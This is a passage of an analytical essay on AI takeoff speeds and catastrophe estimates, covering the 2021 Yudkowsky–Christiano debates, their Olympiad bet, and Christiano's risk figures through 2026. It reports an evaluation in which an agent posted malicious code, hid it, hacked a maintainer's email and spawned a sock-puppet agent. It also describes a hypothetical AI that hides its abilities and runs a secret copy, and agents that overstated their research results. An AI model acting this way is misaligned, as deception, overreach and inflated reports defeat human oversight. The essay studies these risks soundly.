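Three surveys used identical wording to ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which allows a somewhat cleaner comparison. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These surveys also took place at different times, but the 53-point difference between the audience and the undergraduates, both connected with the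 same university, is hard to explain without self-selection.

Familiarity with the arguments didn't predict how worried people were when they arrived. After hearing Soares speak, those who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the idea that the arguments mostly persuade newcomers, but the expert group is tiny, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with Soares right after his talk.

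The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters, AI safety researchers and readers of a particular website. People who find a fast takeoff plausible may be more likely to join a community that worries about AI, where they will also hear arguments that alignment is hard. We can't tell from such a community's average which belief came first.

### What a correlation could show

Even if someone cross-tabulated the 2023 survey and found that researchers who expected an intelligence explosion gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, that wouldn't show that expecting an explosion caused their higher estimates.

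A third belief could lead someone both to expect a fast takeoff and to think catastrophe is likely, as Steven Byrnes's belief in an undiscovered algorithm does. Worrying about catastrophe could also lead people to read more about intelligence explosions and come to find them more plausible.

Mixing different groups can also create a correlation that exists in neither of them. Suppose a survey combines 100 people from a community that worries about AI, who on average give an intelligence explosion a 60% chance and catastrophe a 40% chance, with 100 outsiders, who on average give 10% and 5%. The two answers could be unrelated within each group but would be strongly correlated across all 200 people. In that case, persuading a worried person that there will be no explosion might not change their estimate of catastrophe at all.

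In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group gave higher probabilities than the sceptics both to AI rewriting itself and to catastrophe, so a survey of all 22 people would probably find a strong correlation between the two. But the participants' own conditional estimates imply that changing their minds about whether AI will rewrite itself would close very little of the gap between the groups' estimates of catastrophe.

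A lack of correlation wouldn't prove that takeoff is unimportant either. If half the people who expect an explosion think it would make catastrophe more likely and half think it would make it less likely, the effects could cancel out. The participants' split over explosive growth shows that this can happen.

Asking each person for the risk with and without a fast takeoff would be much more informative. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of speed, because people would also infer something from a fast takeoff about the kind of AI that caused it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered this way, treating each event as a clue about the world in which it happened.

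An experiment could better isolate the effect of beliefs about takeoff by showing evidence about takeoff to randomly chosen participants and measuring how much their estimates of catastrophe changed. The Harvard study measured people's views before and after, but it had no comparison group, and Soares presented the whole case for danger at once. We therefore can't tell from the 6-point rise which part of his argument persuaded people.

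## The 2021 debates on takeoff speeds and what they changed

In 2021, two people debated takeoff speeds at length, and a reader then asked other readers whether the debate had changed their minds. The responses give some idea of what an argument about takeoff can change, though this was far from a controlled experiment.

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to it section by section in an online chat, and Christiano joined him that evening. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript in November. Further sessions followed, along with a mathematics contest forecast that took almost four years to settle.

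### Christiano's 2018 argument

Christiano thought the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligent AI exists. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world by providing almost as much economic growth and military power. Growth would therefore pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%, and the takeoff would be slow by his output-doubling test. People would probably be alarmed well before the most powerful AI arrived.

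The second step depends heavily on financial incentives. If a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, Christiano argued, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would have had six months of absurd profits. Investors who foresee such profits will compete for them and use up the easy improvements. In the chat he added that large jumps do happen, but mostly in areas where few people have been working.

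In much of the essay, Christiano answers arguments for a fast takeoff one at a time. The most important is that chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but only humans build nuclear power plants, so a small change in design seems to have had enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for that kind of usefulness, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it. AI developers select for usefulness all the time, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

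He argued similarly that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He thought each of the arguments for a fast takeoff was compatible with continuously accelerating growth, so combining them didn't make a jump likely.

### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a powerful one, but not that its effects would be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was simply a slower aeroplane. He also asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's value.

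One reason he gave was that performance may depend on the last few pieces of a design. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little that was new, but in his view it broke the trend in Go. Another reason was that the world itself has thresholds, where a small increase in an AI's ability can cause a large change in its behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then it has a reason to act.

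Regulation also creates thresholds. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if testing and approval take most of the time. Yudkowsky therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI could bypass the bureaucracy, at which point everyone would die. Christiano's output-doubling test would then never detect a slow takeoff, even if AI had been improving steadily for years. Christiano answered that factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips could use a great deal of AI, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build things.

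Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, shrinking about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times it grows by about the same factor. He concluded that AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or even an hour.

The comparison does show that a tiny difference can decide whether growth continues. How sudden the growth is depends on how long each generation lasts, which for neutrons is a fraction of a second. If one round of AI improvement took a week, a factor of 1.001 would double the AI's ability only after about 13 years. An explosion would therefore also require much faster rounds or a factor that quickly rose well above one.

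Yudkowsky found Christiano's answer about chimpanzees too easy. Evolution shaped early human brains for things like chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains could also build spaceships. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he argued that a fairly small change to an ape must have opened up many new fields at once. He concluded that there are designs for which a small change has this effect, whatever evolution was selecting for. He granted that the training methods behind systems like GPT-3 might take a smoother path, but he didn't think anyone had shown that they would.

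He also sketched a story in which an AI helps to rebuild itself, realises that it should hide its abilities, and secretly runs an improved copy elsewhere on the internet. He warned readers not to treat this exact scenario as "the lynchpin" of his worldview. It was only a counterexample, meant to show that an AI with 95% of the final design needn't have 95% of the final effect. Self-improvement in general remained important to him, but he thought a sudden takeoff might instead come from the first AI to get much better with more computing power, or the first to find what he called "the real core of generality".

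Finally, he thought Christiano was imagining a world without secrets, where every promising path to powerful AI already has many well-funded teams on it. Real inventions often come from areas that most investors have ignored. One reader replied that a slow takeoff rules out only a single enormous secret. Many medium-sized secrets, each worth perhaps a billion dollars to whoever finds it, could still add up to steadily accelerating growth. That seems right, and the dispute is then about the size of the largest remaining secret, which is very hard to estimate in advance.

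### Danger in a slow takeoff

Yudkowsky described a slow takeoff that he could just about imagine. In it, a company uses a language model to persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, the world economy doubles in four years, and only afterward somebody builds AI that can end the world. He commented, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He reacted similarly to the idea that an AI company might earn large profits for six months first.

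A reader objected that the reply confused two questions, because Christiano's essay is about the speed of progress and doesn't claim that humanity will survive. The objection is fair, but the reply also shows that Yudkowsky's estimate of catastrophe depended little on takeoff speed. Although he expected a fast takeoff, he expected nearly the same outcome without one. In 2025 he told Clara Collier that his case didn't need a fast takeoff, repeating his position from 2021.

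Christiano separated the risk of catastrophe from takeoff speed even more clearly on 21 September, when he discussed why AI is more worrying than biotechnology with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Christiano said that wiping out humanity with biology would require deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas people could lose the future to AI simply by creating competitors with different goals, and avoiding this would take deliberate effort. He called the threat "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed", although a fast takeoff makes it more valuable to prepare in advance.

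Christiano's point was that the basic reason for worrying doesn't depend on speed. He can't have meant that speed makes no difference to the probability of catastrophe, since he had said in 2019 that a fast takeoff was one of the factors that make the risk worse. Yudkowsky said that much of the threat came from AI that "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". But an AI can also become too strong to adjust after a slow takeoff, and he clearly expected that it would, so the quote alone doesn't show that speed mattered more to him than to Christiano.

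The best-known advocates of fast and slow takeoff each thought AI could be catastrophic under the other's scenario. A reader of the first transcript noticed that some people seemed to agree with Christiano because his world sounded easier to survive, but found that world potentially more frightening because the situation might keep changing while people were trying to carry out a plan.

### Cotra's search for the disagreement

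Cotra suspected that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed less about the technology than it seemed. Yudkowsky had said that the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take two hours, but that it might also take a couple of years, which was about what Christiano expected. She asked them how likely they thought each length of time in between was.

Christiano ruled out an intelligence explosion that took only two hours. He considered how long each AI system would take to set off an explosion by itself, and guessed that this time might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate an AI that needed two hours would come about 13 years after one that needed two years, and the slower AI would have finished long before then. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that the faster one had to come more than two years later.

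Cotra then suggested a more precise version, based on how long AI systems would have to run to set off an explosion. For systems like GPT-3 that time is infinite, but at some point it becomes finite. Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large one and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

He also described a simplified model in which humans and AI work on AI research separately. AI output doubles once a year while humans do most of the work. Once AI overtakes them, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on, so all the later doublings together take no more than a year. Measured from when AI overtakes human researchers, even this smooth curve counts as a fast takeoff. Christiano thought the most extreme version, in which AI has no physical effect on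 the economy beforehand, was unlikely but coherent.

Much of the session was about evolution. Christiano guessed that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having larger brains with more neurons, plus the changes that usually come with size. Yudkowsky answered that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could, so if brain size were enough, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. He concluded that our ancestors already had much better "algorithms", which made extra brain tissue worth having. Christiano could accept most of that, because he thought the important improvements came long before chimpanzees and humans separated.

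Cotra asked what Yudkowsky would change if he became convinced that brain size explained most of the difference. He said it would affect his views on takeoff, and that intelligence would be less "dangerous-by-default" in a world where evolution simply added more of the same and got predictable returns. Evidence against his view of evolution could therefore have lowered both the probability he gave to a fast takeoff and his estimates of the risk for a given takeoff speed.

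In a later session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued with Bensinger, Carl Shulman and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Bensinger asked why it should matter that most innovations have little effect at first. He considered it a fact about the physical world whether there is an algorithm within reach that can do science as well as a human without huge amounts of computing power. Steven Byrnes later built his case for a sudden takeoff on the claim that such an algorithm exists. The history of other technologies is weaker evidence about what remains to be discovered than about how companies behave.

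### What the participants changed their minds about

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano ended the first conversation with a new probability of fast takeoff or of catastrophe. Christiano said his main update was about Yudkowsky's beliefs, because he now understood that Yudkowsky thought an unknown company might appear with an AI that ends the world but didn't expect one to appear with a hugely profitable AI. This made the disagreement harder to test, because profits had been Christiano's most general measure of whether an AI was a big deal.

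Yudkowsky and Christiano found few other tests. Yudkowsky said that if AI became common enough to make the world economy grow by 10% in a year, that would sound much more like Christiano's view. Christiano was happy to bet on this, but Yudkowsky could win only if the world ended first. They also expected similar things in the near future, since both mostly extended current trends. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would gradually improve and would speed up programming very significantly before any catastrophe. That is roughly what happened. But Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be surprised if such tools stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two, so their success is only weak evidence against his view.

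One estimate did change during the sessions, though it was about the past. Christiano went through the records of Go programs to see how far ahead of the trend AlphaGo and its successors were. He first thought that AlphaZero, a later version, was about five or six years ahead. After checking the ratings again, he settled on about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He still attributed the jump to how little anyone had previously invested in Go, so the revision didn't make him expect a similar jump in AI as a whole.

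Readers argued about similar evidence from language models. The writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3's average error in predicting text lay near a smooth trend, but hardly anyone had used the trend to predict what GPT-3 would be able to do. Matthew Barnett replied that a measurable trend was still a better guide than the alternatives. Christiano was also willing to forecast practical results, such as revenue and benchmark scores. Both sides could accept the smooth trend and still disagree about whether it would give any warning of a dangerous ability.

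### The reader poll

A reader asked others to rate their views before and after reading the first transcript, on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky). Across the 35 answers, the mean moved towards Yudkowsky, from 5.2 to 6.06, and the median from 5 to 7. Kokotajlo, whose views were close to Yudkowsky's, had predicted that the angry tone of the replies would polarise people, and the results surprised him.

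The poll measured which man's view of takeoff readers agreed with. It didn't measure how probable they thought a fast takeoff was, and a move from 5 to 7 can't be converted into a change in that probability. It also didn't cover catastrophe. A reader could have become convinced that AI capabilities would jump without changing their estimate of extinction risk, as Yudkowsky's own position suggests they might.

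The respondents were also self-selected, since they had finished a very long transcript, the third in a series, and gone on to read the comments. The transcript was uneven, because Yudkowsky answered the whole essay while Christiano mostly tried to work out what they could bet on. One respondent found the exchange so confusing that they hadn't changed their mind. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears a few good new arguments for a view may find it more plausible on the merits, but should become less confident in it overall if they had expected even better arguments. An answer to the poll could reflect either reaction.

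Some people who followed these debates later published higher estimates, but the timing alone is no reason to credit Yudkowsky's arguments. Christiano still gave a hard takeoff 30% in February 2022, the same figure as in 2018, so five months of argument with Yudkowsky hadn't visibly changed his estimate. His later estimate of 40–50% therefore looks like a response to something else, perhaps rapid progress in AI. Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe rose from 5% to above 10% by May 2022, but he gave no new scores that would connect the rise to takeoff.

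### The Olympiad forecast

The most concrete result of the debates was a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which top high-school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano had offered to bet on almost anything, and in the comments under the first transcript, he and Yudkowsky eventually found that they disagreed about how soon AI could win a gold medal.

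At the time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting a similar challenge by 2025, and their median date was 2039. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and put it at 16% or more. Christiano started much lower, at about 1% for 2024 and less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then checked past contests and found that he had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold, which an AI might manage with a lucky choice of problems. So he raised his probability of a gold medal to 8%, and he put 4% on AI solving the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

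In February 2022, Christiano recorded the final numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and explained how losing would change his forecasts. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problem, he would raise both probabilities by less.

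The change from 30% to 50% implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming than if it wasn't, or roughly 13% compared with 6%. By the same numbers, his probability of a hard takeoff would have fallen only to about 28% if no AI had won gold, because he already thought gold was unlikely.

Christiano said the bet mainly tested his intuitions about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. The field had almost no trend to extend, and companies had invested little in it, so a surprise wouldn't contradict his claim that progress is smooth where many people compete. He did think a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the slow, smooth growth of machine learning models.

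The two men didn't disagree by much either. Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance, so he too expected that no AI would win one. If an AI did win, someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, they should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so it would also be reasonable not to update much either way.

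### The July 2025 result

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that their models had scored 35 points out of 42 at that year's Olympiad, exactly enough for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Google had its solutions graded through the Olympiad, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's solutions. OpenAI's model worked within the students' time limits, without tools or internet access. It was also a general language model, which surprised many people who had expected a specialised system to win gold first.

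The median public forecast for an AI gold medal had moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, and to 2026 by July 2024. Yudkowsky's 16% was closer to the outcome than Christiano's 8%, which was about the same as the Metaculus forecast when they made their predictions.

The rules still left some room for argument. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of an AI that existed by the end of 2025, while the final bet required one built before the contest. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said that the longer a company waited to announce a result, the more he would suspect that its developers had adjusted the model after seeing the problems. OpenAI announced its score right after the closing ceremony and Google the following Monday. The market resolved "yes", and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that he had confirmed the result.

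The confirmed result settled who won, but not how much he should change the probability he gave to a fast takeoff. Problem 6, a combinatorics problem, counted as the hardest under his rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance didn't happen. By his own account, this called for a smaller change than from 30% to 50%. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) still listed the hardest problem of the next Olympiad as a milestone for AI, although AI has since gone far beyond school competitions in mathematics.

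There were other reasons for a modest update. Problem 3 was unusually easy for its position, since more than 15% of the human contestants solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the US Olympiad. On this view, attentive observers learned little from the medal in July 2025. They could still have learned a lot relative to their expectations in February 2022, which is the comparison that matters for Christiano's bet. According to Epoch AI, the failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

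The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that results can depend greatly on how much computing time a model gets, how many attempts it makes, and whether its developers report their failures. He therefore declined to comment on scores from tests whose methods the companies hadn't published beforehand. Such differences in testing make it hard to compare the two models with each other or with students, but they cast less doubt on the fact that AI could now write correct proofs for most of an Olympiad's problems.

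Even the full update that Christiano described would affect an estimate of catastrophe more through timelines than through takeoff speed. For example, a hypothetical forecaster who gives transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance, and thinks it would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, has a total estimate of 5%. Raising the chance of transformative AI to 40% would bring the total to 8%. Raising the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% instead would bring it to 5.5% if a fast takeoff adds 10 percentage points to the risk, or to 6.5% if it adds 30.

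## How Paul Christiano's estimates changed from 2019 to 2026

Comparing one author's estimates over time avoids some of the problems of comparing two authors, because a person's definitions and habits of reasoning usually change slowly. By late 2026, after years of arguing for a slow takeoff, Paul Christiano was warning that AI might take over within a year. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he joined the company's board in September 2026.

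Even one author's estimates can cover quite different things:

| Date | Estimate | Event | Horizon and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost to AI risk | No date; about 5% with a concerted effort |
| April 2023 | 22% | AI takeover | No date; allows for realistic efforts to prevent it |
| April 2023 | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
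| September 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year; all things considered |
| September 2026 | 15% | The same | Three years; all things considered |
| November 2026 | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year |
| November 2026 | Significantly above 10% | AI takeover | One year; developers go full speed ahead |
| November 2026 | About a coin flip | AI takeover | Three years; development goes as fast as possible |

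### The estimates from 2019 and 2023

Christiano's 2019 figure is a loss of expected value, not a probability. A 10% loss could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. According to Shah's summary of the AI Impacts interview, Christiano reasoned that few things can each reduce the future's value by a tenth, because otherwise there would be hardly any value left. He also expected developers to try to build AI that does what they want. He therefore started out optimistic and asked how much the arguments for doom should change his view.

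He took two of those arguments seriously. One was that a hostile AI may behave well until it can succeed. The other was that developers don't know precisely what "doing the right thing" means, so they can't select for AI that does it. But he saw several "saving throws", or ways the arguments could fail. There might be no problem, a little effort might fix it, or people might agree not to build AI that destroys value.

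Any one of these would be enough to prevent catastrophe. If each of the three had an independent 50% chance of working, catastrophe would be 12.5% likely. But a fast takeoff would leave less time to fix the problem and to reach an agreement, so it could make two of the three fail together. The 10% estimate probably depended on takeoff speed to some degree, though we don't know how much.

Christiano also didn't think the lack of a solution in 2019 was much evidence that alignment was hard. In his experience, researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove that it can't be solved. Shah doubted that alignment was that clean. Christiano expected to change his mind mainly in response to evidence from more powerful systems, such as an AI that behaved well and then turned against people without causing a catastrophe.

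By April 2023 Christiano gave an AI takeover a 22% chance, with 15 points from AI systems that humans build and 7 from smarter systems that those AIs build later. At least half of his 46% estimate for a ruined future comes from causes other than a takeover. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

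He also roughly estimated a probability of about 50% that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody made any effort to prevent it. Someone else in the discussion put the risk at 95% or more if governments and companies didn't respond effectively. Christiano answered that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that no argument had persuaded him that it was very strongly the default outcome. His moderate 2023 estimate therefore reflected a lot of uncertainty about alignment as well as his view of takeoff.

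### Why 15% is not a fall from 22%

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The 15% is lower than his earlier estimate of 22%, but this does not necessarily mean he had become more optimistic, because the 15% covers only the period up to September 2029 and the 22% had no end date.

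His two September figures imply that, if nothing goes wrong in the first year, the risk over the second and third years together is about 11.5%, or nearly 6% a year. If the risk stayed at that level, the total would pass 22% during the fifth year. The danger could pass once people had learned to control very capable AI, but for his total to be only 22%, the risk over all the years after September 2029 would have to be about 8%.

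In February 2022, when he recorded the Olympiad forecast, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. If he still believed that in April 2023, and if the 22% applied equally to early and late arrivals, he would have put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at about 5 or 6%. He may well have expected transformative AI sooner by then, because GPT-4 had just come out. Even so, 15% in three years looks like a large increase.

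The two estimates also cover slightly different events. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. That is close to the irreversible loss of control in his September statement. He thinks many people could die in either case, but neither estimate is a probability of human extinction.

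### What he said in November

In November 2026, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. A 10% risk would be two and a half times September's 4%.

However, his words don't quite establish such a rise. His earlier estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He may have been giving an order of magnitude, especially since he had told readers in 2023 how much his answers varied from day to day.

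The three-year estimates are better evidence that he had become more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that if AI development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped the true risk was lower because governments might sharply slow development, but Wells quotes him as saying that even then "the risk remains exceptionally high".

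Christiano's 15% estimate in September already accounted for the possibility that development would slow. If a takeover is 50% likely at full speed, a total of 15% requires a 70% chance of slowing, even if slowing makes a takeover impossible. He doesn't think it would, and if the risk with slowing were 10%, the chance of slowing would have to be nearly 90%. That is hard to reconcile with his alarm about where the industry is heading. His overall three-year estimate has probably risen above 15%, but he hasn't given a new one.

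According to Constantin, Christiano attributed his change of view to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to a report by the evaluation organisation METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published that report in November, so it can explain a change after September but not the September estimates.

### A faster explosion and worse-behaved agents

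One of the two reasons Christiano gave for his estimates in September was that AI might soon automate AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have AI capable of this within 18 months. Christiano was extremely uncertain and thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years.

He thought the existing evidence, though very uncertain, suggested that the feedback from full automation might be strong enough to set off a rapid intelligence explosion. If so, algorithms could improve more in six months than they had in the nine years since 2017, when researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be about 18 times the average pace over that period, and he believed it would lead to superintelligence. MacAskill's best guess is three to five years' worth of progress in the first year.

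The other reason was that companies train AI agents with reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent to get as much reward as possible. Christiano had long thought that such training could in theory motivate AI to undermine human control, seek power and hide what it had done, if that helped it get something related to reward. In his September statement, he wrote that recent incidents suggested the problem was no longer merely theoretical.

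*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an example he gave in Toronto. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a task. When the human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done. It also hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

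This is partly the kind of evidence that Christiano said in 2019 would change his mind. The agent deceived people and resisted their attempts to stop it, but it did so to finish an assigned task, and its behavior didn't reveal a hidden plan to take over. Rohin Shah's argument that short-term cheating need not turn into long-term goals still applies, but Christiano's argument requires only a high enough chance that some future system, under the same kind of training, will seek power when it can keep it.

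Between 2023 and 2026, Christiano came to expect an intelligence explosion sooner and also saw more evidence of misalignment, so his estimates don't cleanly show how much takeoff matters. In the formula for P, f and a may both have risen. He also thinks an explosion and misalignment affect each other, since an explosion would make the technical problem of alignment harder and quickly make failure more damaging.

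We can still put a limit on how much alignment explains. If Christiano gave a takeover a 22% chance in 2023, his estimate of the risk if somebody built AI capable of one must have been at least 22%. That estimate can't exceed 100%, so it can't have risen by more than a factor of about 4.5. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2023 he would have put the chance of a takeover in the following year at 0.2%. Rising from 0.2% to 10% is a fiftyfold increase. A change in his view of alignment could explain a factor of 4.5 at most, and the remaining factor of 11 or more would have to come from expecting dangerous AI sooner.

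Expecting a takeover sooner is different from expecting a fast takeoff, but the two are hard to separate over a single year. World growth had not visibly taken off by late 2026, so a takeover by late 2027 would almost certainly require a fast takeoff. For his one-year estimate, b is therefore close to zero, and ruling out a fast takeoff would remove nearly all of the risk. His 22% estimate from 2023 also covered slow takeoffs, so ruling out a fast one could have removed a much smaller share of it.

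### Dividing 10% by one-third

In the November interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (Patel, 2026), Christiano also gave a chance of "maybe" one in three that developers would build superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. Dividing his 10% by this gives about 0.3, which could be read as a rough estimate of *a*, the risk he sees in a fast takeoff.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the one-third assumes that nobody slows down and the 10% doesn't. He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. If he meant 20%, for example, the result would be 0.6. Alternatively, we could keep the 10% and lower the one-third to allow for slowing. If that reduced the chance of superintelligence within a year to 20%, the result would be 0.5.

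Both corrections raise the answer, and so does accounting for the deadline, because developers might build superintelligence in the eleventh month and lose control of it in the fourteenth. That case would count towards the one-third but not the 10%. But AI might also take over without being superintelligent, in which case part of the 10% doesn't belong in the calculation. And if "more like 10% than 1%" is compatible with September's 4%, the result could be as low as 0.12. The safest conclusion is only that he considers a rapid arrival of superintelligence very dangerous but doesn't regard catastrophe as certain.

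His coin-flip estimate gives a better lower limit, because it assumes fast development throughout. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and superintelligence isn't certain to arrive within three years, the risk if it does arrive must be above 50%. If the chance of it arriving in that time were two-thirds, for example, the risk would be 75%. In 2023, he estimated a 50% risk for a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. Companies developing AI as fast as possible would presumably still make some effort, so his estimate of the danger for a given level of effort seems to have risen as well.

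According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better training and grading to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Several approaches together could do better, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

Christiano also thinks slowing down may fail unless companies first improve their security. If a company built very powerful AI and then delayed using it, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it and continue the work. He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. Constantin reports that Christiano admits few people share this view. If he is right about theft, the risk under a deliberate slowdown depends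 on security as well as on how much alignment work people do with the extra time.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence for his premise about automated research is a report by METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

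Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, compared the results with Anthropic's safety policy. Under that policy, progress is "dramatically accelerated" if it is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI plausibly caused the increase. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded that the company seemed to have met it already. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

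Research speedups could compound, much as in the simplified model Christiano described in 2021. If research already runs at twice its old speed, and its speed doubles again after each year's worth of progress at the old rate, the successive steps take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, for a total of 12 months. If the speed instead stays at twice the old rate, the same 12 months bring only two years' worth of progress. METR's measurement is compatible with both outcomes.

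*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gives a reason for doubt. Epoch AI checked whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time. Of the models that had not seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human technique's improvement, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the technique.

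The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a problem for alignment as well as for automation, because many safety plans depend on trustworthy research reports from AIs. It is also roughly what we would expect from Christiano's argument about reward, if training rewards reports that look successful.

The two findings are compatible. Anthropic can double its pace by having AI write code and run experiments while people still choose most of the ideas. Epoch AI tested whether agents could manage without people, which is much closer to the full automation that Christiano thinks would start an explosion. The test is quite demanding because it compares the agents with researchers who succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget might have failed too. The test also covers only one invention, and AI agents are improving quickly. The result is evidence that full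 automation hasn't happened yet, but only weak evidence that it won't happen within a year or two.

### Whether the feedback would keep going

Even full automation might not cause an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought expect very rapid progress with or without one, so their main forecast doesn't settle whether the feedback would sustain itself. Toby Ord's paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines that question more directly.

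Ord starts from an equation that economists often use:

rate of improvement = k × A^r

A is the ability of the AI, or how efficiently it uses computing power, and k is a constant. Growth is exponential if r is 1 and slower than exponential if r is below 1. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects A to become infinite, but the equation could describe a real explosion until some limit slows it.

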